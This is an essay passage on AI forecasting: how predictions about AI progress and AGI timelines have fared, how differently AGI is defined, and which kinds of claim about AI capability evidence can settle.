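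Predictions that models will never do something are especially easy to check. In January 2022 Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this. By 2023 chatbots built on text-trained models were correctly saying that the object moves. They may have learned this from discussions of his example, but they also answered variations on it.

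In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (September 2024), van Rooij and colleagues predicted nothing better than decoys for the next few decades. The prediction still stands, but only two years of that period have passed. It is also hard to disprove, because they didn't say which test a system would have to pass to count as more than a decoy.

Checking off a list doesn't reveal what is missing from it, but there is a way to estimate how much is missing. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed it during the Second World War, and ecologists now use it to estimate how many species they have yet to see. Suppose examiners give a model random tasks from a stated scope, collect 200 failures and sort them into kinds. Then

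chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total failures

If 12 kinds have turned up only once, the chance is about 12/200, or 6%. If most kinds have turned up only once, the list is far from complete.

Like any estimate from a random sample, this one measures how often unlisted failures occur, not how much they matter. It also depends on how finely the examiners divide failures into kinds, and it covers only tasks that people already give to the model. Nobody could have seen a chatbot lose track of a week-long project before agents could attempt one, so the list may grow because systems have improved.

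### Whether anyone would notice

Experts might be close to the goal without recognising it. Yudkowsky supports this with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Three-quarters of the students who were alone responded, but only 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care did. Students looked to the others to see whether they were worried, and the actors seemed calm.

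A fire alarm lets people leave a building without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. It does this even though, in Yudkowsky's view, it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. He predicts that AGI will have no such alarm, because people will be able to explain away every sign short of AGI itself.

He adds that even the people closest to an invention often misjudge its timing. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. When people cannot yet see how to do something, it feels much the same to them whether it is two years away or fifty.

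Yudkowsky chose cases in which the experts were too pessimistic, but predictions about AI have often been too optimistic. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and in 2008 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, expected AI to pass human level in the mid-2020s. A feeling that the goal is near therefore seems no more reliable than a feeling that it is far. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's claim that people can rarely predict such events with confidence more than a year or two ahead.

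He once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, and one predicted that scores on Winograd schemas would not rise from 50–60% to 80–90%. That prediction seems to have held for the two years, but a language model passed 90% soon after, in 2019.

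Forecasts like this one resolve quickly, and anyone can score them. They are the best reply to Yudkowsky, because a forecaster who knows the usual direction of the errors can correct for them.

Most forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed a panel of AI experts and other forecasters about a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A comment on the post cautions that there were only 15 problems, and that GPT-5.2 solved five, only two of which no earlier model had solved.

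The same thing happened with METR's time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert expected that by the end of the year, the longest tasks a model could complete 80% of the time would take people 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

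Forecasts about mathematics were less accurate. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, although mathematicians have not yet validated the proof. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted such progress, and the psychologist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

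More ambitious forecasts have often predicted faster progress than occurred. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. According to *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an anonymous tracker, four of the five predictions that had come due were misses, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The tracker picks the most prominent predictions, so its sample is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

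Forecasters can therefore correct for known errors when they predict test scores a year or so ahead. The record of past forecasts helps much less in predicting when AGI will arrive, because no forecast of its arrival has yet come true.

The closest thing so far to a clear warning came in November 2026, in a report by METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. They estimated that scores for the company's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8 and reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. Within days, several prominent forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier.

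The evidence was still open to argument, much as Yudkowsky had predicted. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much". Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

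The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was surprised that anyone had needed the report, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* he asks why people had not believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress. One answer is that a report from an outside group made the belief respectable. Another is that companies have an interest in sounding successful, so an independent estimate was better evidence than their own claims.

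### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Published dates for advanced AI range from 2027 to the middle of the century, but they refer to different events. FRI asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, gave 2047.

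The AI Futures Project's dates are for narrower events. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. With AI at that level, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

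Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, but he now expects it in 2028 or 2029. He uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). The forecasting website Metaculus has separate questions for "weakly general AI" and for the first general AI system.

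| Forecaster and date | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
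| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | A company would give up its human software engineers before its coding AI | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers alone are worth more than the best human ones without AI | 2027 |

A forecast date for AGI can be much later if the definition requires AI to master every occupation. Suppose there are 100 occupations, and a forecaster thinks AI has a 95% chance of mastering each one by 2035. If the chances were independent, the probability of mastering all of them by then would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. They aren't independent, so the real probability would be much higher, but still below 95%. The same forecaster could therefore give an early date for software engineering and a very late one for AGI.

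The wording of a question can shift forecasts by decades. Yudkowsky describes a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. When the question was about automating every occupation, the figure was 121 years. A partial explanation, from a comment on his essay, is that people asked about occupations had first given dates for several particular jobs, and may have felt they had to give a later date for automating all of them.

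Different end points explain only part of the spread. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, a capability close to FRI's definition of AGI. FRI's median expert put only about a 20% chance on AGI by 2039 (25% of the 80%). Some of this gap may be because the experts answered half a year before METR's report, but the two groups probably also disagree about how much AI can speed up its own development.

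The AI Futures Project's own model had not predicted the acceleration either. In August, even its most aggressive version put the chance of the speed-up that the group now infers from METR's report below 4%. The same month, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, which left their extrapolation without a known endpoint.

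Forecast dates on Metaculus may be a poor measure of distance. A 2023 forum post was titled *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. By July 2026 models had improved enormously, yet the median forecast for weakly general AI was still about two years away, and the date for a general AI system had hardly moved. The date for weakly general AI may have slipped partly because the question sets specific conditions that nobody may bother to test, including passing a strict Turing test and learning an old video game from limited practice.

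Forecasters can also keep predicting the same wait for AGI without making a mistake. A comment on Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected number of remaining rolls is always 20, even just before the last one. If AGI depends on a discovery that could come at any time, the expected wait may not shrink as the discovery gets closer. The predicted number of years then measures the forecaster's uncertainty more than the system's distance from the goal.

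Most of these dates concern paid work, which a machine could do differently from a person, and none is for human-like understanding. Hassabis comes closest to addressing understanding. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and checking whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would be excellent evidence that the system understands physics, but nearly everyone who understands falling objects would fail, so failure would not rule out human-like understanding.

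### What would settle a claim

Some claims about distance are easy to refute because they allow no exceptions. One wrong answer refutes the claim that a model never gets a small sum wrong, and one success refutes the claim that no model will ever do a certain task. Tests can't prove either claim, however many give the expected result. Whoever makes such a claim has to say in advance what would count as an exception. LeCun did this, but van Rooij and colleagues did not.

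Claims about rates and trends can survive individual failures, but the evidence supports them only within a stated range. If a model gives no absurd answers to 3,000 random questions, that limits its rate of absurd answers only for the range of questions sampled. METR's time horizons hold for its own kinds of task up to about 16 hours, and Barnett and Besiroglu's bound on compute holds only if the loss curve continues. Whether or not AI can automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027, the outcome won't refute a forecast that gave it a 35–65% chance. Only a long series of forecasts can show whether events that a group gives a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time.

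Other claims can be settled in only one direction. Someone could prove that human-like AI is possible by building it, but no number of failures would prove it impossible, because the next attempt might work. The claim that models still lack some unknown essential part is just as hard to refute, since a search that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place. Turing made a similar point in 1950 about whether human behaviour follows complete laws. *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* quotes him as writing that we know of no circumstances in which we could say, "We have searched enough. There are no such laws."

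No observation of a machine could settle Searle's claim about programs, because two people could agree on everything a model does and every number inside it and still disagree about whether it understands a word.
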